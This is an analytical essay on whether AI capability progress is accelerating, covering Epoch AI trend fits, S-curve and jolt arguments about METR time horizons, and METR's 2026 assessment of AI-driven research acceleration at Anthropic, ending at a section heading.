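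WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Models taking that test have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have done little reinforcement learning aimed at these conditions. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up on other tests, but the evidence is thin because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

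The three positive results are not fully independent. They rely on many of the same models and lean towards mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work with less checkable answers. The choice of the winning curve also depends partly on hindsight, even when it is tested on unseen data, because someone in mid-2024 couldn't have known to fit a separate line to reasoning models.

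Several upward-bending curves forecast almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves was an S curve or had a ceiling, though the broken line and the pair of lines could have shown a slowdown. The study is therefore good evidence that progress accelerated, but it has little bearing on whether progress will later level off.

Epoch AI estimated the ECI trend separately in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data to December 2025. It found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The score rose about 15 points a year after that date, which implies about 8 points a year before it. A later Epoch AI estimate, using data to the start of September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of about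 16 points a year.

Those three rates cover overlapping periods, and different start dates could explain the differences between them. So the ECI rose at one steady rate until 2024 and has risen at a faster steady rate since.

### Why a positive third derivative proves little

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) suggests that AI capability may be "jolting". If C is capability, its first derivative C′ is the speed of improvement, its second derivative C″ is the acceleration, and its third derivative C‴, which Orban calls the jolt, shows whether the acceleration is rising. Orban treats a lasting positive value of C‴/C as evidence of superexponential growth, but ordinary exponential growth also meets this criterion, so the test cannot distinguish between the two.

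The third derivative of an exponential, C = e^(kt), is k³e^(kt), which is always positive. The ratio C‴/C is the constant k³, so money growing at fixed compound interest passes the test, as do several curves that grow more slowly.

| Curve | Percentage growth rate | Third derivative | C‴C / (C′C″) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic, t³ | Falls | Positive | 1/3 |
| Logistic, below 21% of its ceiling | Falls | Positive | Below 1 |
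| Logistic, above 79% of its ceiling | Falls | Positive | Negative |
| Exponential | Constant | Positive | 1 |
| Hyperbola | Rises | Positive | 3 |

A logistic curve therefore passes even when it has almost stopped growing, because its deceleration is shrinking. The ratio in the last column, which Orban also defines, classifies these five cases correctly if the threshold is 1 instead of 0.

A positive jolt is neither sufficient nor necessary for doubling times to shrink. Orban concedes that it isn't sufficient but calls it necessary. The function 1 + t² is a counterexample, because its third derivative is always zero, yet its percentage growth rate rises between t = 0 and t = 1. The direct test is whether the logarithm of C bends upward, which happens when C × C″ is greater than (C′)². This test needs only the first two derivatives, and Epoch AI in effect applied it to METR's horizons.

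Third derivatives are also hard to estimate from noisy scores. If measurements are equally spaced and have random errors of the same size, the simplest estimate of a third derivative combines four measurements and has about 4.5 times the error of a single measurement. The simplest estimate of a second derivative combines three and has about 2.4 times the error.

Orban used simulated data to test a more elaborate detector based on the height, pattern and duration of the jolts. It found 95% of true jolts at low noise and 85% at high noise, with false alarms in 5% and 15% of cases respectively. He says he had no suitable real series to test it on. The paper offers a hypothesis and some software, but no new evidence that AI progress has sped up.

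### One break, several futures

Growth since the break around 2024 could continue in at least three ways. It could be the steep part of a new S curve, in which case it will slow once reinforcement learning has produced most of the gains it can. It could be a lasting move to a faster constant rate. Or it could be the first visible part of a J curve, in which case it will keep accelerating.

Two details suggest that a new method, rather than general feedback from AI research, caused the speed-up. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper line, whereas a feedback loop should bend the trend gradually. The speed-up also appeared on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, but not on WeirdML. Marcus also credits much of the recent progress to tools around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers. If he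 is right, these tools are another new method with its own limits.

One reason growth may slow again is that spending on reinforcement learning can't keep rising as quickly. A company can increase this spending much faster than its total spending while it is a small part of the budget, but only about as fast once it is a large part. However, a new method can also start a J curve if the models it produces help researchers find the next method sooner.

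A hypothetical example shows how long it takes to tell these futures apart. Suppose a horizon doubled twice a year before a break and has doubled four times a year since. If the new wave fades, the horizon might double three times in the next year and twice in each of the two years after that. If the new rate holds, it doubles four times each year. On a J curve, it might double five times, then six, then seven. The table gives the horizon's total growth in each case.

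| Further years | New wave fades | Steady new rate | J curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8-fold | 16-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 | 32-fold | 256-fold | 2,048-fold |
| 3 | 128-fold | 4,096-fold | 262,144-fold |

After one year, neighbouring columns differ by a factor of two, which is about METR's usual margin of error, in either direction, for a single model. After two years they differ by a factor of eight, and even a noisy test should separate them if it still has tasks that the best models fail. A second steepening without a new training method would suggest feedback, especially if it also appeared on tests like WeirdML. If growth instead slowed first in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning has had longest to work, that would suggest a fading wave.

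In the roughly two years since the 2024 break, the faster rate in the ECI has stayed about constant. This is evidence against a wave that fades within two years and against a J curve as steep as the one in the table, but it is consistent with a longer wave, a slower J curve or a plain exponential at the new rate. Released models may also give an incomplete picture. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that results from released models could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview with no change of rate, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models now rule this out.

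## Fitting S curves to AI test results

Epoch AI's tests for acceleration did not include an S curve. Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania fitted one to METR's time horizons and concluded that growth had already passed its inflection point. They posted the paper in February 2026 with a question as its title, but ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the final version as *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

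### A logistic curve through 15 models

The data were METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had fitted an S curve in an appendix to its original study and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025, more than five months before the newest model in the data. Their logistic curve had an average squared error of 27.4, compared with 339.9 for METR's exponential. The horizons are in minutes, so the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes.

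The paper plots the ceiling without giving its value, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here falls in mid-2025. The best models at that time had horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes, which implies a ceiling between three and four hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was already most of the way to that ceiling.

Ge and colleagues scored both curves by their errors in minutes, and they concede that this comparison is unfair. They had chosen their logistic curve to minimise those errors, whereas METR had chosen its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of minutes. This is a bigger problem than the logistic curve's one extra parameter. With 15 data points, a 1.3-fold reduction in squared error is enough to justify that parameter under the corrected Akaike criterion, and the logistic curve reduces the error twelvefold.

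The choice matters because horizons differ so much in length. Suppose a curve predicts exactly twice the true horizon for each of three models.

| Model | True horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.001 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 29 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 minutes | 26,244 | 1 |

A fit in minutes penalizes the same proportional error 900 times as heavily for the newest model as for GPT-4. A curve could put GPT-2's horizon at a thousandth of its true length and barely worsen the fit. The result therefore depends mostly on the last few models, and the first five years of data hardly constrain it.

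Fitting the curve in minutes suits someone who wants to know how much work AI can take over, because they care about hours, not about whether a 2019 model managed two seconds or four. The older models may also be a poor guide if growth changed in kind in 2024. But a fit in minutes gives the most influence to the newest horizons, which are also the least certain in minutes because the uncertainty in METR's estimates is proportional to the horizon. For recent models it is often a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

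The choice of scale also affects what an inflection point means. When horizons are plotted in minutes, it means only that the monthly gain has stopped increasing. Ge and colleagues say that progress since OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, looks like a straight line in minutes. If so, the doubling time was already lengthening well before June 2025.

### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason for a plateau. In their account, bigger models and more data drove growth until further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then took over. They write the horizon as

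h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r),

where b is the ability of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. With logistic curves for b and r, the fit puts the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

Ge and colleagues tried two other shapes for b and r. The average squared error was 204 with logistic curves, 512 with splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials) and 2,875 with exponentials, which they took as support for the logistic version. But the exponential version's error is more than eight times that of METR's plain exponential, which it should be able to match because it becomes a plain exponential as γ₂ shrinks to zero. A model can have a larger error than its own special case only if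 it was fitted to minimize something other than that error. Ge and colleagues fitted these models to individual passes and fails on METR's tasks and calculated the errors in minutes afterwards, so the errors are weak evidence about the shape of growth.

The estimate for base ability has little direct support either. At most one of the six models released after November 2024 ran without reasoning, so there is almost no data on what base models could do after their supposed slowdown. The theorem about products of logistic curves doesn't support the estimate, because it assumes a ceiling for every factor. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a plateau unless a new breakthrough arrives.

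The underlying worry is still reasonable, and METR raised a version of it a year earlier. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) suggests that training models to act as agents, taking many steps towards a goal, might have given a one-time boost from easy gains. Horizon growth would slow once developers had used up those gains. METR thought such training was more likely to keep growth above the 2019–2024 rate.

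### What the next models did

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the newest model in the data. Before Ge and colleagues posted their paper, METR had published a time horizon for it of 4 hours 49 minutes, well above the ceiling. This estimate alone was not decisive, because *How to game the METR plot* quotes a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Later in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling, and even the lower end of its interval, five hours, was above the ceiling. METR had switched to its enlarged set of tasks by then, which may explain part of the gap but not a factor of three. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to horizons in hours, and on that scale the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress combined.

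The old exponential's forecast was also too low. Doubling every seven months from the 50-minute horizons of early 2025 gives only about three hours in February 2026. The two-part model, which tracked METR's exponential at that stage, was too low as well.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the Wharton paper first place in its "hall of fame" of wrongly identified S curves. Ge and colleagues could reply that their stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and that they call continued exponential growth plausible. They have a good case on fragility, since METR's long-run trend missed by a factor of four within a year and a single additional model would have changed their own curve considerably. But they dropped the question mark from the final title, and their abstract makes a stronger claim, which has fared badly, that the data don't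 support exponential growth even over short periods.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a more careful analysis, reaches a similar view of the data but doesn't predict a plateau. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, then tries four curves for how ability changes over time, one of which levels off. All four predict held-out results almost equally well. The levelling curve almost never reaches tasks that take a person a month, while the other three reach them, on average estimates, between November 2027 and September 2028. The analysis also tries a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but METR's results up to early 2026 did not shift the estimate of that date from the starting assumptions, so they give as little evidence about a singularity as about a ceiling.

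A METR researcher replied that steady or slightly accelerating growth would probably fit the full record since 2019 better. When the analyst added the older models, the four curves still scored about the same, and all of them fit the bend around 2024 poorly.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see in advance

Suppose time horizons follow a perfect logistic curve with an initial doubling time of four months. The table shows what a forecaster would see as the curve rises.

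| Share of ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Time until inflection | Shortfall from a pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.04 months | 27 months | 1% |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months | 10% |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months | 25% |
| 50% | 8 months | None | 50% |

When the time horizon on an S curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the inflection point is about a year away, but the doubling time has lengthened by less than two weeks. METR's estimates of the doubling time changed by much more than that when it changed its tasks or the starting year of its trend. At the inflection point, the horizon is half what it would be on the exponential, which is about the margin of error for a single recent model. Several models in a row would have to fall below the exponential before anyone could be confident of a slowdown.

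That is the favourable case, in which the forecaster knows that the curve is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, consider S curves in general. They write growth as

dy/dt = k × H(y) × y,

where k is the initial growth rate and H is a braking term that falls from 1 to 0 as y climbs to its ceiling L. Early data say a lot about k and very little about H. On a logistic curve H is 1 − y/L, so the brake comes on gradually from the start. But H could equally stay at 1 until y reaches L/2 and only then begin to fall. Growth is then exactly exponential for the first half of the climb, and even unlimited, noise-free data from that half would fit any higher ceiling just as well. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve anyway will get a definite ceiling, but it comes from the choice of formula.

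In one experiment, Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, all from before the inflection point, and estimated the ceiling from them. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But the method started by treating every ceiling from 0 to 2 as equally likely, and the middle of that range is the true ceiling, which gave it an advantage real forecasters don't have. Individual estimates also had much larger errors than the averages.

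Logistic curves fitted before the inflection point tend to place it too early and the ceiling too low. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast and moved forward with it until the real one arrived, while the estimated ceiling tended towards twice the current level. They therefore suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will slow suddenly. Ge and colleagues' results have the same features, with an inflection point within six months of the last data point and a ceiling less than one and a half times the latest horizon.

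Early data may also come from an unrepresentative part of the process. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population with a small group and a large one. Both epidemics had the same number of cases for 18 days, while the infection spread mainly in the small group, and then the curves separated sharply. AI tests may have a similar weakness because they mostly cover software and mathematics. Fast growth in those fields is weak evidence of where progress on messier work will level off.

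The test itself could even cause a plateau in the results. If it has no tasks left that are hard for the models, as is nearly the case with METR's enlarged set, their measured horizons may level off or fluctuate regardless of how their ability changes.

### Counting famous AI systems

In a 2025 study in *Physica A*, Jin and colleagues fitted waves of logistic growth to the cumulative number of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023. Their data go back further than METR's.

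| Wave | Systems added | Fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 |

They expect the third wave, the era of deep learning, to fade between 2035 and 2040 if no fundamental innovation arrives. The decline would be in the number of new systems per year, since a cumulative count can't fall. That number would be about 30% of its peak in 2035 and 10% in 2040, according to their fitted curve.

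The curve's midpoint is within two years of the last data point, and the total levels off at about twice its 2023 value. Fitted S curves tend to produce such values whether or not growth is about to slow. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between them, and these don't match the curve for the total well. Their midpoints are 2018, 2023 and 2022 respectively, all earlier than the total's midpoint, and their ceilings add up to only about 1,190 systems. Systems with some other origin could explain part of the mismatch, but unstable estimates are a simpler explanation.

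Jin and colleagues say the poor fit of the exponential "strongly refutes" the view that AI will keep growing exponentially, but their own table is less clear. A single logistic curve has a lower squared error than the exponential, but recent years dominate that measure. On average percentage error, the exponential does better, at 35% against 50% for the logistic. Three waves fit much better than either, with an error of about 3%. For the total count, though, the three-wave model's Akaike score is better by a negligible 0.3 points than that of a formula from the study of financial bubbles. That formula, in which growth accelerates towards a critical date with faster and faster oscillations, is much closer to a J curve than to an S curve.

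More importantly, a count of systems may not measure capability at all, since GPT-4 and a modest image classifier each add one to the total. If training the best systems becomes too expensive for all but a few companies, the number of new systems could fall while each one improves faster than before. Changes in what companies publish, or in which systems the compilers consider famous, would also change the curve's shape. Computer chess ratings rose through both AI winters, so ability can keep improving even when fewer famous systems appear.

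As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the number of AI papers posted online since 2008 and again found a midpoint around 2024. Paper counts reflect research effort more than results. This series also ends in 2023, so it may have the same bias. The study provides some evidence about how many people and organisations are joining the field, but it is poor evidence about when AI systems will stop getting better.

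### Plateaus called too early

Forecasters have often expected a trend to level off long before it did. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a well-known chart of forecasts from the International Energy Agency's yearly report, the *World Energy Outlook*. Year after year, the agency expected the amount of new solar power installed annually to level off or dip, but it kept growing. The United Nations made a similar mistake when it repeatedly projected that declines in countries' birth rates would soon slow. The decline may finally have slowed in South Korea, but birth rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

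Sandberg and colleagues add two examples of failed forecasts, for oil and COVID-19. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasts also placed the peak in the near future. Production kept rising, so these forecasts failed despite good data and a plainly finite supply of oil. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed study used a logistic model to predict that the pandemic would peak that October, with 14 million infections in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

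These examples are not a fair sample, because both works collected them to make a point. Nobody has counted how often forecasters call a plateau correctly. Hubbert correctly predicted that United States oil production would peak around 1970, and the peak stood for more than four decades until shale oil pushed production above it. Anyone who doubted the population hyperbola in 1960 would also have been right. The failures still deserve some weight because they have a known cause. A curve fitted to early data puts the inflection point too close to the present, so forecasts of a plateau should often be premature even when a ceiling does exist.

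### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander, who wrote *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, bases his "as long again" default for unexplained trends on a rule called Lindy's law. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave the rule a statistical form. Suppose we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The chance that it ends within the next y years, given that it has already lasted a years, is then

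y / (a + y).

With a = 7 and y = 2, this is 2/9, which is Alexander's 22% for AI. But the rule's 90% range is extremely wide, from about four months to 133 years.

The table shows how far the answer moves with the starting date.

| Trend, as of 2026 | Age | Median time left | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth since 2024 | 2 years | 2 years | 50% |
| Scaling of language models since 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
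| Deep learning since 2012 | 14 years | 14 years | 12.5% |

Alexander says that Lindy's law should be applied from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that was around 2024, not 2019, so by his own rule there is an even chance of another change by 2028. The law doesn't indicate whether that change would be a plateau or the start of a J curve.

Another objection is that we may not be observing the trend at a random moment. People argue about when growth will end once it has become spectacular, which may be late in its life. The rule also fails for anything with a typical lifespan. We know how long people live, so we don't expect a 90-year-old to reach 180. The physicist Carlton Caves, whose critiques Sandberg and colleagues cite, argues that Gott's method has some truth in it but is far from as universal as Gott claimed.

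Sandberg and colleagues also point out that the rule applies to time, not height. An S curve is near its floor or ceiling most of the time, so an observer is least likely to find it halfway up. Expecting a trend to last as long again is therefore very different from expecting it to rise as far again. At four months per doubling, seven more years would bring 21 doublings, which would turn a 16-hour horizon into about 16,000 years of full-time work.

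Few people would accept that figure as a default, and Alexander regards the rule as a last resort for people who treat AI as a black box. He prefers forecasts based on the causes of growth. An epidemiologist can estimate the size of an outbreak from the number of people still able to catch the disease, long before growth in case counts slows. For AI, the nearest equivalents are the supply of chips, the cost of data centres and the pace of algorithmic progress. Ge and colleagues' model uses only release dates and test results.

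## Measurements inside AI companies

Release dates and test scores show how fast AI models are improving, but not why. For feedback to produce a J curve, AI has to speed up AI research, and each generation of models has to speed it up by more than the last. The best evidence on this is in AI companies' internal records of unreleased models' scores, the computing power used in each training run, and the time researchers need to try an idea. Outsiders got their first detailed look at such records in the autumn of 2026.

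### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most extensive outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI, which it used mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the evaluators did not try out the unreleased models.

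Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team said it would not be surprising if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the team found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but argued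 that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

Anthropic had already reported less acceleration in public than in private. Its public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's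 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How benchmark scores become a factor of 1.9

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. It found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

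Steady growth in index points corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so nearly doubling the rate gives a steeper exponential. A horizon that used to double every eight months would double every four months and a little more for as long as the new rate lasted.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When the evaluators changed other choices, such as the assumed spread of difficulty among tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Recent gains are larger than they look if the hardest benchmark questions are further apart in difficulty than the method assumes, and smaller if they are closer together.

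The factor also depends on which models are included. It falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from every developer are counted, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the 1.9 is an artefact of that error.

Including unreleased models, by contrast, raises the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's explanation that its own figure is higher because it includes these newer models. According to Zvi, the equivalent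 document for Opus 5.5 had given a figure of at least 1.5 six weeks before the METR report. A J curve would produce rising estimates like these, but so would a single lasting change of slope that becomes clearer as more models arrive. The earliest estimate, 1.5, was also only a lower bound.

METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, lists ways METR could be wrong. The true acceleration could be smaller because the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be larger because the AECI has sometimes risen less than the models' real-world impact, or because some growth rates have recently gone up again. The last reason is the most relevant to a J curve, but outsiders cannot see the evidence for it.

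### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company's AI progress would also speed up if its training compute grew faster. METR says it is confident that this did not happen at Anthropic. The company's training compute kept growing, but not at a faster rate, so it can explain the earlier rate of progress but not the speedup.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions add up, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help from AI and is progressing at 2 times that rate with it, so the extra help makes research about two-thirds faster. Because the total is uncertain, AI's contribution is too. It would be 0.24 times the old rate if the true total is 1.3, and 1.6 times the old rate if the total is 3.

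Anthropic's staff disagree about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that was published only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". dprkay (2026) highlights that line in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

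Staff estimate that AI multiplies their own productivity by far more than two. In informal Slack polls in October, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't necessarily make a company equally faster. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

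The poll result and the factor of two could still both be right. Suppose that 55% of the time needed to build a better model used to go to work that staff can speed up, and the remaining 45% to training runs and other waiting. The table shows how the company's pace changes if the waiting can't be shortened.

| Staff speed on their own work | Company's pace |
|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 1 |
| 6 times | 1.85 times |
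| 12 times | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited | 2.2 times |

In this example, doubling individual productivity from 6 to 12 makes the company only about 9% faster. Staff could report large gains every few months while the rate of progress hardly changed. Whether Anthropic is in this position depends on its bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

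### Code written and work led

Anthropic has published two other measures of how far AI has taken over its research. It reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a personal note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tries to estimate from this how much research output has increased. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and applies several standard economic models, all of which imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He warns that others at METR disagree.

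A textbook formula, in which a researcher's output equals √(code × other work), shows where the disagreement could come from. If only code increases eightfold, output rises 2.8-fold. But if AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, useful code has grown only 2.7-fold, and output rises 1.6-fold. Counting all the code but giving it a weight of one quarter instead of one half has nearly the same effect, raising output 1.7-fold. The result therefore depends mainly on assumptions about what the extra code is worth.

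The other measure is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason to be cautious about the level. A year earlier, the company's engineers said in a survey of 132 people that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). That survey asked about individual tasks, so the two percentages do not form one series.

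Even if Claude instantly finished the 26% of the work it leads and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, which is too little to explain a doubling of speed. Most of the gain must come from help with work that people still lead. Consistent with this, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although they described "signs of life".

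The index matters more for forecasting future progress. If a share s of the work is done instantly, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − s), which is 2 times when s is 50%, 5 times at 80% and 10 times at 90%. A share that rises at a steady pace therefore raises the maximum faster and faster. This is one way the AI assistance of 2026 could turn into an accelerating loop, provided that the last tasks to be automated aren't much harder than the first.

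### One step at two companies

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, has a simpler explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. Nearly all of the roughly twofold speed-up in the public ECI in 2024 came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024, but their slope also roughly doubled in late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. If the 2024 break came from reinforcement learning on reasoning, Anthropic may have got the same benefit later.

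This account has much in its favour. It uses public scores and explains why progress at the frontier has not doubled twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier break to AI research assistants, which were too weak at the time. The account also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025, when Anthropic's break occurred. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI accounted for most of the extra speed by October 2026. Some of METR's grounds for that judgement are redacted, so the two explanations can't be compared on equal terms.

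Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, putting it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 came out later and scored only one point above the line. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Mythos could be a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute. Its price is about five times higher, which suggests that the model is about five times larger. A company can't repeat such a large increase at every release, so it would bring future gains forward without changing the long-run rate.

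A jump alone does not fit the internal data. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the slope afterward was still 1.63 times the slope before. The ratio rose to 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks later, to give researchers time to put the model to use. These are informal fits to a few points with large error bars. dprkay thinks progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times. Two increases in a row would look like the start of a J curve, unlike a single increase to 1.9 times the old rate, but the published scores are not enough to tell which happened.

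### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's evidence comes largely from benchmarks, while OpenAI has published success rates on its researchers' actual work. OpenAI's first series, published in September 2026, gave monthly rates from January to July. In November it published a longer series using a revised method. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth.

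In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the actual task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time with the length benchmarks would predict. He converts ECI scores into predicted hours by assuming that task length doubles with every five points. The predicted lengths are 33 times the actual ones for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

| Company | 80% horizon on real tasks | Benchmark estimate implied by Naam's ratio |
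|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 16 minutes | Nearly 9 hours |
| Google | About 9 minutes | About 6 hours |

Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the tools that agents use. Some of the remaining gap comes from how METR timed the tasks. It timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would cut the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold.

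As with the criticisms of METR's chart, a constant gap does not change the shape of growth. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the 2025 scenario "AI 2027" implied.

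On longer tasks (two to four hours), however, OpenAI's estimated success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. In METR's success formula with β = 1, that requires the horizon to grow 2.85-fold in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months, which is close to the benchmark trend. A shallower success curve would require even faster growth.

Agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent fraction of short ones. This would flatten the success curve and slow growth in the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Researchers probably also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate at any given length. Naam's conclusion that real-world capability grows slowly is therefore well supported for work that requires reliability, but much less so for AI research as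 a whole.

Feedback from AI assistance requires less reliability than feedback from fully automated research. An agent that succeeds half the time can save a researcher much effort if its work is quick to check. But a chain of ten unsupervised steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds only 11% of the time. Slow growth in 80% horizons is therefore compatible with large gains from assistance, such as those METR found at Anthropic, but it is evidence against an early move to fully automated research.

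Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing nothing as detailed as OpenAI's data. The clearest signs of acceleration and of unreliability therefore come from different companies, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's agents would do better on OpenAI's tasks.

### Spending as a rival explanation

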